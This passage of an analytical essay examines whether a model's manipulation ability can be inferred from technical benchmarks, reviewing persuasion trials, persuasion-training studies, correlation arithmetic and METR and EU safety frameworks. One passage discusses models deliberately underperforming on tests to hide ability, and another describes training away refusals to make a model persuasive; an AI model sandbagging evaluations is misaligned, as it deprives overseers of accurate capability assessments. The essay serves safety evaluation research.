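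During coaching, the debaters could see what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 1.6 more factual claims per conversation and gained 1.0 point, a gain that could be due to chance (interval −0.5 to 2.5).

The researchers suspected that the AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its messages. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. So in one condition they held the AI to the debaters' length and speed. Its effect fell by 4.2 points (interval 2.8 to 5.5), and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The models' parameters were the same in both conditions, so a change in general ability can't explain the drop.

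The limit also reduced checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims in a conversation, which Hackenburg's group calls information density, explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer significant.

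The experiment doesn't prove that claims caused the effect, because length and speed changed at the same time and there were only 13 groups. But people's ratings of the slowed-down AI fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned from it, and only about half as much for making them feel understood.

Changing opinions and changing behaviour may also be different skills. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research which found that effects on attitudes and actions could be uncorrelated, and that dense information was less effective at getting people to act politically. For their donation test, they therefore told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what a gift would achieve. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, and fundraisers from a firm that had worked for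 the charity raised it by 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about political issues, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

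### Training as an experiment

Unlike comparisons between models, a training experiment can show whether persuasion and technical skill would diverge if a developer worked on only one of them. Ideally, researchers would measure a model's persuasive effect on people and its scores on general benchmarks, train it to persuade, and measure both again. If persuasion rose while the benchmark scores stayed flat, the two skills would be at least partly separate, as the "contingent" explanation of benchmark correlations predicts.

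In their 2025 trial, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive. One was to train Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from earlier in the trial. This had no significant effect on persuasion (+0.26 points, *p* = 0.23).

The other method used a copy of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the trained copy of GPT-4o picked the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.32 points on average. The small Llama model went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 3-point gain would take about 80 times the compute, which is more than the roughly 50-fold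 difference between the small and large Llama models.

This result may not cleanly separate persuasion from general ability. The method doesn't alter the Llama model that writes the replies, so that model's own benchmark scores can't change. But participants were talking to a combination of Llama and GPT-4o, and a combination that picks the best of 12 answers might also do better on a mathematics test. Some of the gain may therefore come from GPT-4o's general ability, applied to a weaker model's drafts. The result still matters for safety tests, because testing the small model alone would miss what it can do with a good selector.

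The same method helped the developers' own models much less, adding 0.63 points on average (*p* = 0.003). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, so the selector has less to choose from.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a model in three stages and tested it on people after each one. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B already modified to refuse less. It still refused their instruction to make a text more persuasive, so they first trained it on conspiracy websites, which made it compliant. Next they trained it on written arguments for various claims. Finally, they gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to prefer the one that had changed readers' minds more.

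One study had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico. Each person read texts from a model at one stage of its training, from GPT-4, or from a neutral source.

| Source of the texts | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.06 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.10 |
| Llama after training on arguments | 0.18 |
| Llama after training on preferences | 0.19 |
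| GPT-4 | 0.05 |

Training on arguments produced a gain of 0.30 standard deviations (*p* = 0.006), with a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.51 based on about 170 people in each group. The preference stage added 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, although its interval includes gains of up to about 0.24.

Dalmiere and colleagues describe persuasiveness as trainable, and their result supports that, but they report no general benchmark scores. Their only broad check of the model's quality was having DeepSeek-V3 label outputs as coherent or gibberish while they were choosing training settings. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the second stage. A model just trained on conspiracy websites probably argues badly, so training on arguments may have restored ordinary competence rather than added persuasive skill. In Hackenburg's first trial, basic competence at the task separated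 persuasive models from unpersuasive ones.

The results also warrant caution because the researchers did not preregister the study and their supplementary analysis doesn't fit their main results. That analysis puts GPT-4 about 0.13 above the neutral text for people with typical starting opinions, even though the averages for the two groups are almost identical. It is surprising that GPT-4 did not beat the neutral text, because GPT-4 Turbo was among the most persuasive models in Hackenburg's much larger first trial.

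Two other training studies used simulated persuadees. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models argued for false claims, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris rather than Munich. The paper lists 11 psychological strategies, including appealing to authority, repeating a claim and flattering the listener. No strategy worked best in every case. An appeal to authority persuaded GPT-4o of the claim about Roth, while a long list of plausible arguments worked better for a claim about a British artists' society.

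Ju and colleagues then trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to prefer messages that had convinced a listener over messages that had failed. After training on 3,000 examples, the models succeeded more often with most of the strategies and used a wider range of them without instructions. The researchers also tested the trained models on MMLU and report no noticeable effect on general ability. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the ideal test. But MMLU is only one benchmark, and damage to coding or long tasks would hardly change its scores. The listeners were also language models that only had to accept or reject a fact.

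Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics in which a sender influences a rational receiver by choosing which information to reveal. They trained Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, where the reward for each attempt was the change in a simulated receiver's opinion on a seven-point scale. The receiver during training was always Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the results for three rounds of persuasion and one of their two training methods, which performed similarly.

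| Receiver | Change in opinion before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The gains carried over to receivers not used in training, so the model had not just learned one receiver's weaknesses. The trained model changed Llama 3.1 8B's opinion by 0.38 points, close to the 0.44 points that a 70-billion-parameter Llama achieved without this training. GPT-4o (0.62) and DeepSeek-R1 (1.27) remained well ahead, as expected if general ability also matters. The results also depended heavily on the receiver. Before training, the small model changed Mistral's opinion by 1.34 points, more than DeepSeek-R1 changed Llama's.

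| Experiment | Who the model persuaded | Change in persuasion | General scores before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o picks Llama's replies | People | About 6 to 9 points (8-billion model) | Not given; the writing model did not change |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, two versions of GPT-4o | People | 8.62 to 11.76 points | Not given |
| Dalmiere and colleagues, training on arguments | People | 0.10 to 0.18 | Not given |
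| Ju and colleagues, training on preferences | Language models | Higher for most strategies | MMLU, no noticeable change reported |
| Cheng and You, reinforcement learning | Language models | 0.21 to 0.38 | Not given |

Persuasion increased in every row, but only one row includes a general benchmark score. Apart from OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o, the training was narrow. Learning from a few thousand arguments is unlikely to have improved a model's mathematics much, so the missing scores were probably flat or slightly lower. This is a guess, and much of the case for treating persuasion as separate depends on it.

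### Whether information density is general ability

Someone who believes in a strong general factor can plausibly explain these results. Models persuade by supplying facts, and supplying many relevant facts quickly takes knowledge and fluency, which general benchmarks measure. On this view, training for persuasion only teaches a model to use an ability it already has.

Some of the evidence fits this view. In the 2025 trial, each extra claim in a conversation was associated with a 0.30-point gain in persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences between conditions, and 75% among the developers' own models. Among models with the same conversation training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate.

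But the number of claims also depends on instructions. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, though its knowledge was the same. Two models with the same knowledge can therefore differ a lot in how much they tell people, and a knowledge benchmark would not show which is more persuasive.

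The claims don't have to be true to persuade people either. In the 2026 trial, the total number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If knowledge were what persuades, accurate claims should have been the better predictor. People also hardly noticed false claims, as the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Telling a model to make things up doesn't seem to help, though. In the 2025 trial, Llama 3.1 405B made more false claims when researchers told it to use fabricated information, but it didn't become more persuasive.

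The increase in claims also accounts for too little of the gain from training. Letting GPT-4o pick the replies added about 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims account for 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained, or about 15%. The true share may be higher, since an extra claim probably has a larger effect in a conversation with few claims. Even so, GPT-4o was probably selecting for something besides the amount of information.

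In their 2026 comparison of leading models, Chen and colleagues used the same instruction to concentrate on facts and found that its effect depended on the model. This casts doubt on the general rule that denser information is more persuasive.

| Model | Effect with a plain instruction | Effect when told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
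| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was about as persuasive as any model when it chose its own approach, but its effect fell by nearly half when it was told to use facts. Across almost 4,800 conversations, the use of sources and numbers had no association with how far people changed their minds. Suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association. This may be partly because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already agrees. The trial covered only two issues, so it doesn't overturn the larger trials, but it shows that presenting many facts isn't the only way to persuade.

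The reply is therefore most convincing for weak models. A model that can't stay on topic can't fill a conversation with relevant claims, so its low general ability limits how persuasive it can be. The small Llama model could already do both. For models like it, how much information they supply and how they use it depend heavily on post-training, instructions and whatever else developers add.

None of this shows how much facts matter in manipulation, because the trials measured open argument about public policy and charity.

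## Inferring social inability from technical inability

The developer's colleague wanted to skip the manipulation test because the model had already failed the technical ones. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model fails tests of hacking and autonomous work.
2. Across models, social skill rises with technical skill.
3. Therefore this model's social skill is below the level at which it could do serious harm.

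Inferring social inability from technical inability requires four assumptions beyond the two premises. The model's technical failures must reflect inability rather than unwillingness. The correlation between technical and social skills must be strong enough to predict a single model's social skills. The level at which social skill becomes harmful must be higher than technically weak models reach. And the model must not have had training in persuasion that the other models lacked.

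### Whether the failure is real

METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, publishes template policies for developers. One of these, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, treats a failed task as strong evidence of inability only if the model still fails after a serious effort to make it succeed. That effort should match what a malicious person with full access to the model might try, such as training it on harmful tasks, improving its prompts, connecting it to tools and running several copies together.

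Without that effort, the colleague's argument can start from a wrong estimate of technical skill. Suppose a model with average technical skill refuses many of the hacking tasks, so it scores one standard deviation below average. An evaluator who mistakes the score for ability will expect weak social skills too. But because the model's technical skill is average, its social skill is as likely to be above average as below it, however strong the correlation between the two.

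Models can also underperform deliberately. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (European Commission, 2025) counts it as deception when a model detects a test and does badly on purpose. If evaluators inferred social inability from technical inability, a model that hid its hacking ability in this way would look too weak to deceive anyone.

### Predicting one model's social skill

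Now suppose the technical score is accurate. Let *t* be the model's technical skill and *d* the dangerous level of social skill, both in standard deviations from the average of all models, and let *r* be the correlation between the two skills. If both are normally distributed, the best guess for the model's social skill is *r* × *t*. Actual models scatter around that guess with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²), so

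chance of exceeding the dangerous level = 1 − Φ((*d* − *r* × *t*) / √(1 − *r*²))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*.

Suppose the dangerous level of social skill is the average (*d* = 0) and a model is one standard deviation below average on technical skill (*t* = −1). If the two skills have a correlation of 0.6, the best guess for the model's social skill is −0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.8 around that guess. The dangerous level is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 of these standard deviations above the guess, so the model has a 23% chance of exceeding it. The table gives the chance for other correlations and dangerous levels.

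| Dangerous level of social skill | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | Under 0.01% | 2% | 9% |
| Average | 2% | 23% | 38% |
| One standard deviation below average | 59% | 69% | 77% |

A correlation of 0.6 would be respectable in a research paper, but in the middle row it leaves nearly a one-in-four chance of a serious mistake. The chance would be 50% with no correlation, so knowing that the model is technically weak only halves it.

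The correlation is also uncertain. In Shanghai AI Lab's trial with people, the rank correlation between persuasion and MMLU-Pro scores was 0.8, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 0.96. If we treat it as an ordinary correlation, 0.8 gives a 9% chance in the middle row, but 0.3 gives 38% and 0.96 gives 0.03%, so a developer can't put much weight on the 9% figure.

Range restriction also changes the calculation. Suppose technical and social scores have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, but the developer compares its model with close rivals whose technical scores spread only 30% as widely. Within that group, the correlation is 0.53. If the dangerous level of social skill is the group's average, a model whose technical score is one standard deviation below the group's average has a 27% chance of exceeding it. The chance is this high because one standard deviation within the group is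 only 0.3 of a standard deviation across all models, so the model is only slightly behind. Combining the correlation across all models with the distance measured within the group would wrongly give the earlier figure of 2%.

### The order of models and the level of danger

The table shows that the dangerous level can matter more than the correlation. In the bottom row, the model is more likely than not to be dangerous even when the correlation is 0.9. A perfect correlation would not solve this, because it determines only how the models rank.

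Epoch AI's capability index, which gives each model a single number for its capability, helps show why. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which measures how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. As capability increases, the modelled score follows an S-shaped curve from chance level to 100%.

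In an invented example, five models have capabilities from 1 to 5. A hacking test has difficulty 4 and a persuasion test has difficulty 2. Both tests have the same slope and follow the curve 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (capability − difficulty))).

| Model | Capability | Hacking score | Persuasion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0% | 12% |
| B | 2 | 2% | 50% |
| C | 3 | 12% | 88% |
| D | 4 | 50% | 98% |
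| E | 5 | 88% | 100% |

Both tests put the models in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. If 50% is dangerous on either test, D and E are dangerous hackers, while B, C, D and E are dangerous persuaders. The colleague would infer from C's 12% on hacking that it is not a dangerous persuader, although its persuasion score is well above 50%. Ho and colleagues call the single number over-simplified and point out that developers can optimise a model for one benchmark, so scatter in real models' scores would add to this problem.

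There is some evidence that models become useful for persuasion at a lower level of general ability than for hacking. In Hackenburg's first trial, GPT-4 Turbo was not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, which would be very bad at serious hacking. The harm from persuasion also depends on how many people it reaches, and a small model is cheap to run in millions of conversations.

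The European code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This is different from moving survey answers by a few points and could require much more skill.

Developers have found it easier to define a dangerous level for hacking than for harmful manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets the hacking level at the ability to solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. It has a similar eight-hour level for machine learning projects. For harmful manipulation, it has only a placeholder telling the developer to define a measurable level. Until the developer does so, the colleague's conclusion that the model is "below the dangerous level" has no definite meaning.

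### Refusals and training for one skill

Refusals distort the correlation that the argument relies on. Dementaviciute and colleagues found a correlation of −0.57 between general capability and the False Claim test, largely caused by refusals. With this correlation, the formula gives a model one standard deviation below average on technical skill a 76% chance of being above average at misleading people. This figure is not credible, because the scores mix ability with willingness.

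Dementaviciute and colleagues warn that a single low score may give "a false sense of safety". They want regulators to ask which tasks a developer used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals. The answers matter most for models whose parameters anyone can download, because users can train the refusals away.

Training can also break the link by raising social skill alone. Suppose a developer trains a finished model only to persuade, and this raises its social skill by half a standard deviation without changing its technical scores. If the correlation before training was 0.9 and the dangerous level of social skill is the average, the chance that a technically weak model exceeds that level rises from 2% to 18%. A gain of one standard deviation raises it to 59%. A stronger correlation leaves less scatter around the predicted social skill, so a modest gain from training is larger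 relative to that scatter.

Choosing the best of several replies made a small Llama model as persuasive as a much larger one, a gain that the small model's technical scores would not have predicted. A correlation across models whose developers mostly neglected persuasion is weak evidence of how persuasive a model trained for sales will be.

### Prerequisites and reference models

People who write safety cases accept proxies, but correlation alone is not enough for them. Clymer and colleagues and METR both ask for proxy tasks that seem to be prerequisites of the dangerous capability. Shoe size correlates with reading ability in children because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it isn't a prerequisite, and a child with small feet may still read well. Hacking likewise seems to correlate with persuasion without being a prerequisite for it, since a person can use flattery to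 get someone's savings without finding a software bug.

Persuasion has prerequisites, such as the basic task completion that Hackenburg's first trial measured. If a model still can't write a legible argument for its assigned side after serious training, the developer can rule out that it could manipulate people through text. This test is cheap to run and doesn't require people to persuade, but it can rule out only very weak models.

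A developer can also compare its model with one that has already been tested. METR says that comparing general capabilities will sometimes be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous one. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such comparisons as common. In its example, the benchmarks cover the same field as the hazard, biology, and a new model consistently scores lower on them than a model previously judged safe to release.

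A reference model helps with the problem of levels, because its own test results show where at least one safe level lies. The remaining problem is scatter, which a large enough margin can cover. Suppose the reference model is as persuasive as its technical score predicts, and the developer accepts a 1% chance that the new model is more persuasive. The new model's technical skill then has to be lower by this margin:

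| Correlation between technical and social skill | Margin needed below the reference model |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 standard deviations |
| 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 7.4 |

With a correlation of 0.3 the method is nearly useless, because it requires a larger gap in technical ability than almost any two models have. With 0.6 it can work if the reference model is strong. If a leading model two standard deviations above average had passed a persuasion trial with people, the method would cover any model more than 1.1 standard deviations below average, which is about one model in seven. This holds only if the reference model passed because it lacks the skill. If it passed because it refuses, a weaker model that doesn't refuse could be more dangerous.

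The colleague's argument is strongest when used for screening. Trials with people need thousands of participants, so running one for every small model would be wasteful. A general score can screen out the weakest models with little effort, and when it wrongly flags a harmless model, the only consequence is an extra test.

METR's template for developers behind the frontier takes a similar approach, setting three conditions for treating a model as safe without expensive tests. The model must score below a threshold on general benchmarks such as MMLU. It must also score well below leading models and human experts on cheap benchmarks for each dangerous capability. Finally, the developer must not have trained it specially on chemical or biological data. METR sets the thresholds low because it regards simple benchmarks as "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities".

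The template lists chemical and biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research, and leaves room for other dangers, but it does not list persuasion. To cover persuasion, a developer would have to add an easy-to-run persuasion benchmark and a condition that it has not trained the model to change people's minds. The template also calls for a full evaluation whenever a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months, to catch improvements from later training. Persuasion training uses little compute, so it would not trigger the compute rule.

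### What the European code allows

The colleague might look for support in the European code's rule on models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which appears in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code is voluntary, and the Commission says this chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

A developer that signs the code must always assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. For each of these it must also define a measurable level of danger that the model has not yet reached. The developer decides separately for each risk whether a model is similarly safe, so a good result on hacking doesn't carry over to manipulation. To qualify, a model must meet three conditions:

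- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen than with the reference model.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on the relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- No known difference between the models, such as in their tendencies or safeguards, could materially increase the risk.

Copies of the chapter differ on which benchmarks they require. A web copy maintained by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, requires benchmarks of both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. The European Commission's PDF, dated 10 July 2025, requires only relevant benchmarks. The first wording clearly rules out the colleague's shortcut. Under the second, a developer could argue that a mathematics benchmark is relevant to manipulation, but the evidence for that is poor.

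The difference matters because a model can satisfy the rule by tying with the reference model. If the benchmarks measure only general capability and the reference model is typical for its level, a model that ties with it has a 50% chance of being more persuasive, at any correlation short of perfect. Both versions require a safety margin for uncertainty, but neither specifies its size.

The rule's choice of reference models is a weak point. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody has tested it for manipulation, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The chapter's drafters mention OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as models already subject to the rules, so these could in principle be reference models for their own developers. Published persuasion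 trials might count as reasonable grounds against some models, but the code doesn't settle that.

A developer whose model qualifies as similarly safe no longer needs independent evaluators or a published summary of its safety report. It must still run its own evaluations, because the measure that requires them has no exception for such models. For those evaluations, the developer must give its testers the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and look for refusals that make it seem less capable.

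EU law does use a general proxy earlier, to determine which models the rules cover. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A small model trained to be very persuasive would be far below that threshold, so the chapter's tests for manipulation would probably never apply to it. A study from the EU's Joint Research Centre proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, which might catch more such models if the benchmarks covered manipulation well.

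### A study that would settle the loading

No existing study gives a reliable loading for persuasion on the general factor, though a single new study could. The automated tests cover enough skills but simulate the people being persuaded, and the trials with people cover too few models or don't report general benchmark scores.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that researchers should specify how an ability relates to other abilities before they build tests of it. Otherwise a test may leave out important parts of the ability. For example, researchers might predict that two manipulation tests in different formats will correlate more closely with each other than either does with a coding test. If the results show the opposite, the two tests probably don't measure a single skill.

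With the fifteen models that Dementaviciute and colleagues tested, a rank correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.27. Sixty models would be much better. The 95% interval would then run from about 0.84 to 0.94 if the true correlation were 0.9, from 0.41 to 0.74 if it were 0.6, and from 0.05 to 0.51 if it were 0.3. The sample should range from models with a few billion parameters to the frontier and leave out near-copies of the same base model. About twenty should be leading models of similar ability and date, so that researchers can estimate the correlation among the models regulators care about most.

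**Tests.** Two social tests are too few to reveal a separate social factor, so each skill needs at least three.

| Skill | Possible tests | Who responds to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Mathematics, coding, science, long autonomous tasks | Nobody (fixed answers or automatic checks) |
| Social reasoning | False-belief stories, emotion ratings, choosing a response | Nobody (answers agreed by people) |
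| Open persuasion | Policy arguments, charity donations, health advice | People |
| Manipulation and deception | Getting someone to say a secret word, hidden-role games, defending a false answer in a quiz | People, who learn the truth afterwards |

These manipulation tests are mild enough to try on volunteers who have agreed that they might be deceived. They can't show whether a model could carry out a real fraud.

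Dementaviciute and colleagues planned their sample sizes with a formula that also works for studies with human participants. The reliability of a model's average score is *s*b² / (*s*b² + *s*w² / *n*), where *s*b is the standard deviation between models, *s*w is the standard deviation between responses to the same model and *n* is the number of responses. If models' true effects have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is roughly what the 2025 persuasion trial suggests, and people's responses to the same model have one of 25, a reliability of 0.8 requires 400 conversations per model, or 24,000 per test for sixty models. Six tests would require 144,000 conversations. If each person had three, that would take 48,000 people, fewer than the 76,977 in the 2025 trial. A reliability of 0.9 would require more than twice as many.

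A cheaper design would use people for ten or fifteen models and simulated persuadees for the rest. It would work only if people and simulated persuadees ranked those ten or fifteen models in nearly the same order, and the two rankings did not match that closely in Shanghai AI Lab's data.

Each developer would have to supply both the released version of its model and a version without refusal training. The study would use the version without refusal training to measure ability, and the difference between the two versions to show the effect of safety training. For both versions, the researchers would count open refusals and quiet ones, such as correcting a false claim instead of defending it, and report them separately from success. Without the developers' cooperation, the study could measure ability properly only for open models.

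The researchers would estimate the general factor from the technical tests alone. They would then calculate each social test's loading on that factor and check whether the social tests still correlate with each other after controlling for it. The loading can replace the correlation in the prediction formula. Loadings of about 0.9 for open persuasion, manipulation and deception, with no remaining correlation between the tests, would justify using technical scores to screen out models that are well behind a tested reference model. Loadings of 0.6 or less would mean that the developer needs separate social tests for nearly every model.

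Professional persuaders should take the same tests, because the dangerous level has to be set against a fixed reference outside the group of models. METR suggests using human expert performance as one way to set warning thresholds for private benchmarks still in development. If even the weakest models matched the professionals, technical tests could not show that a model is safe, however high the loadings were.

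The researchers should also train about ten of the open models to persuade and then repeat all the tests, because a high loading across today's models would mostly reflect how developers train them now. If persuasion scores rose by half a standard deviation or more while the technical scores stayed the same, any rule that relied on the loading would need a condition about persuasion training. If the technical scores rose too, that would be much stronger evidence for a single underlying ability than any table of correlations.
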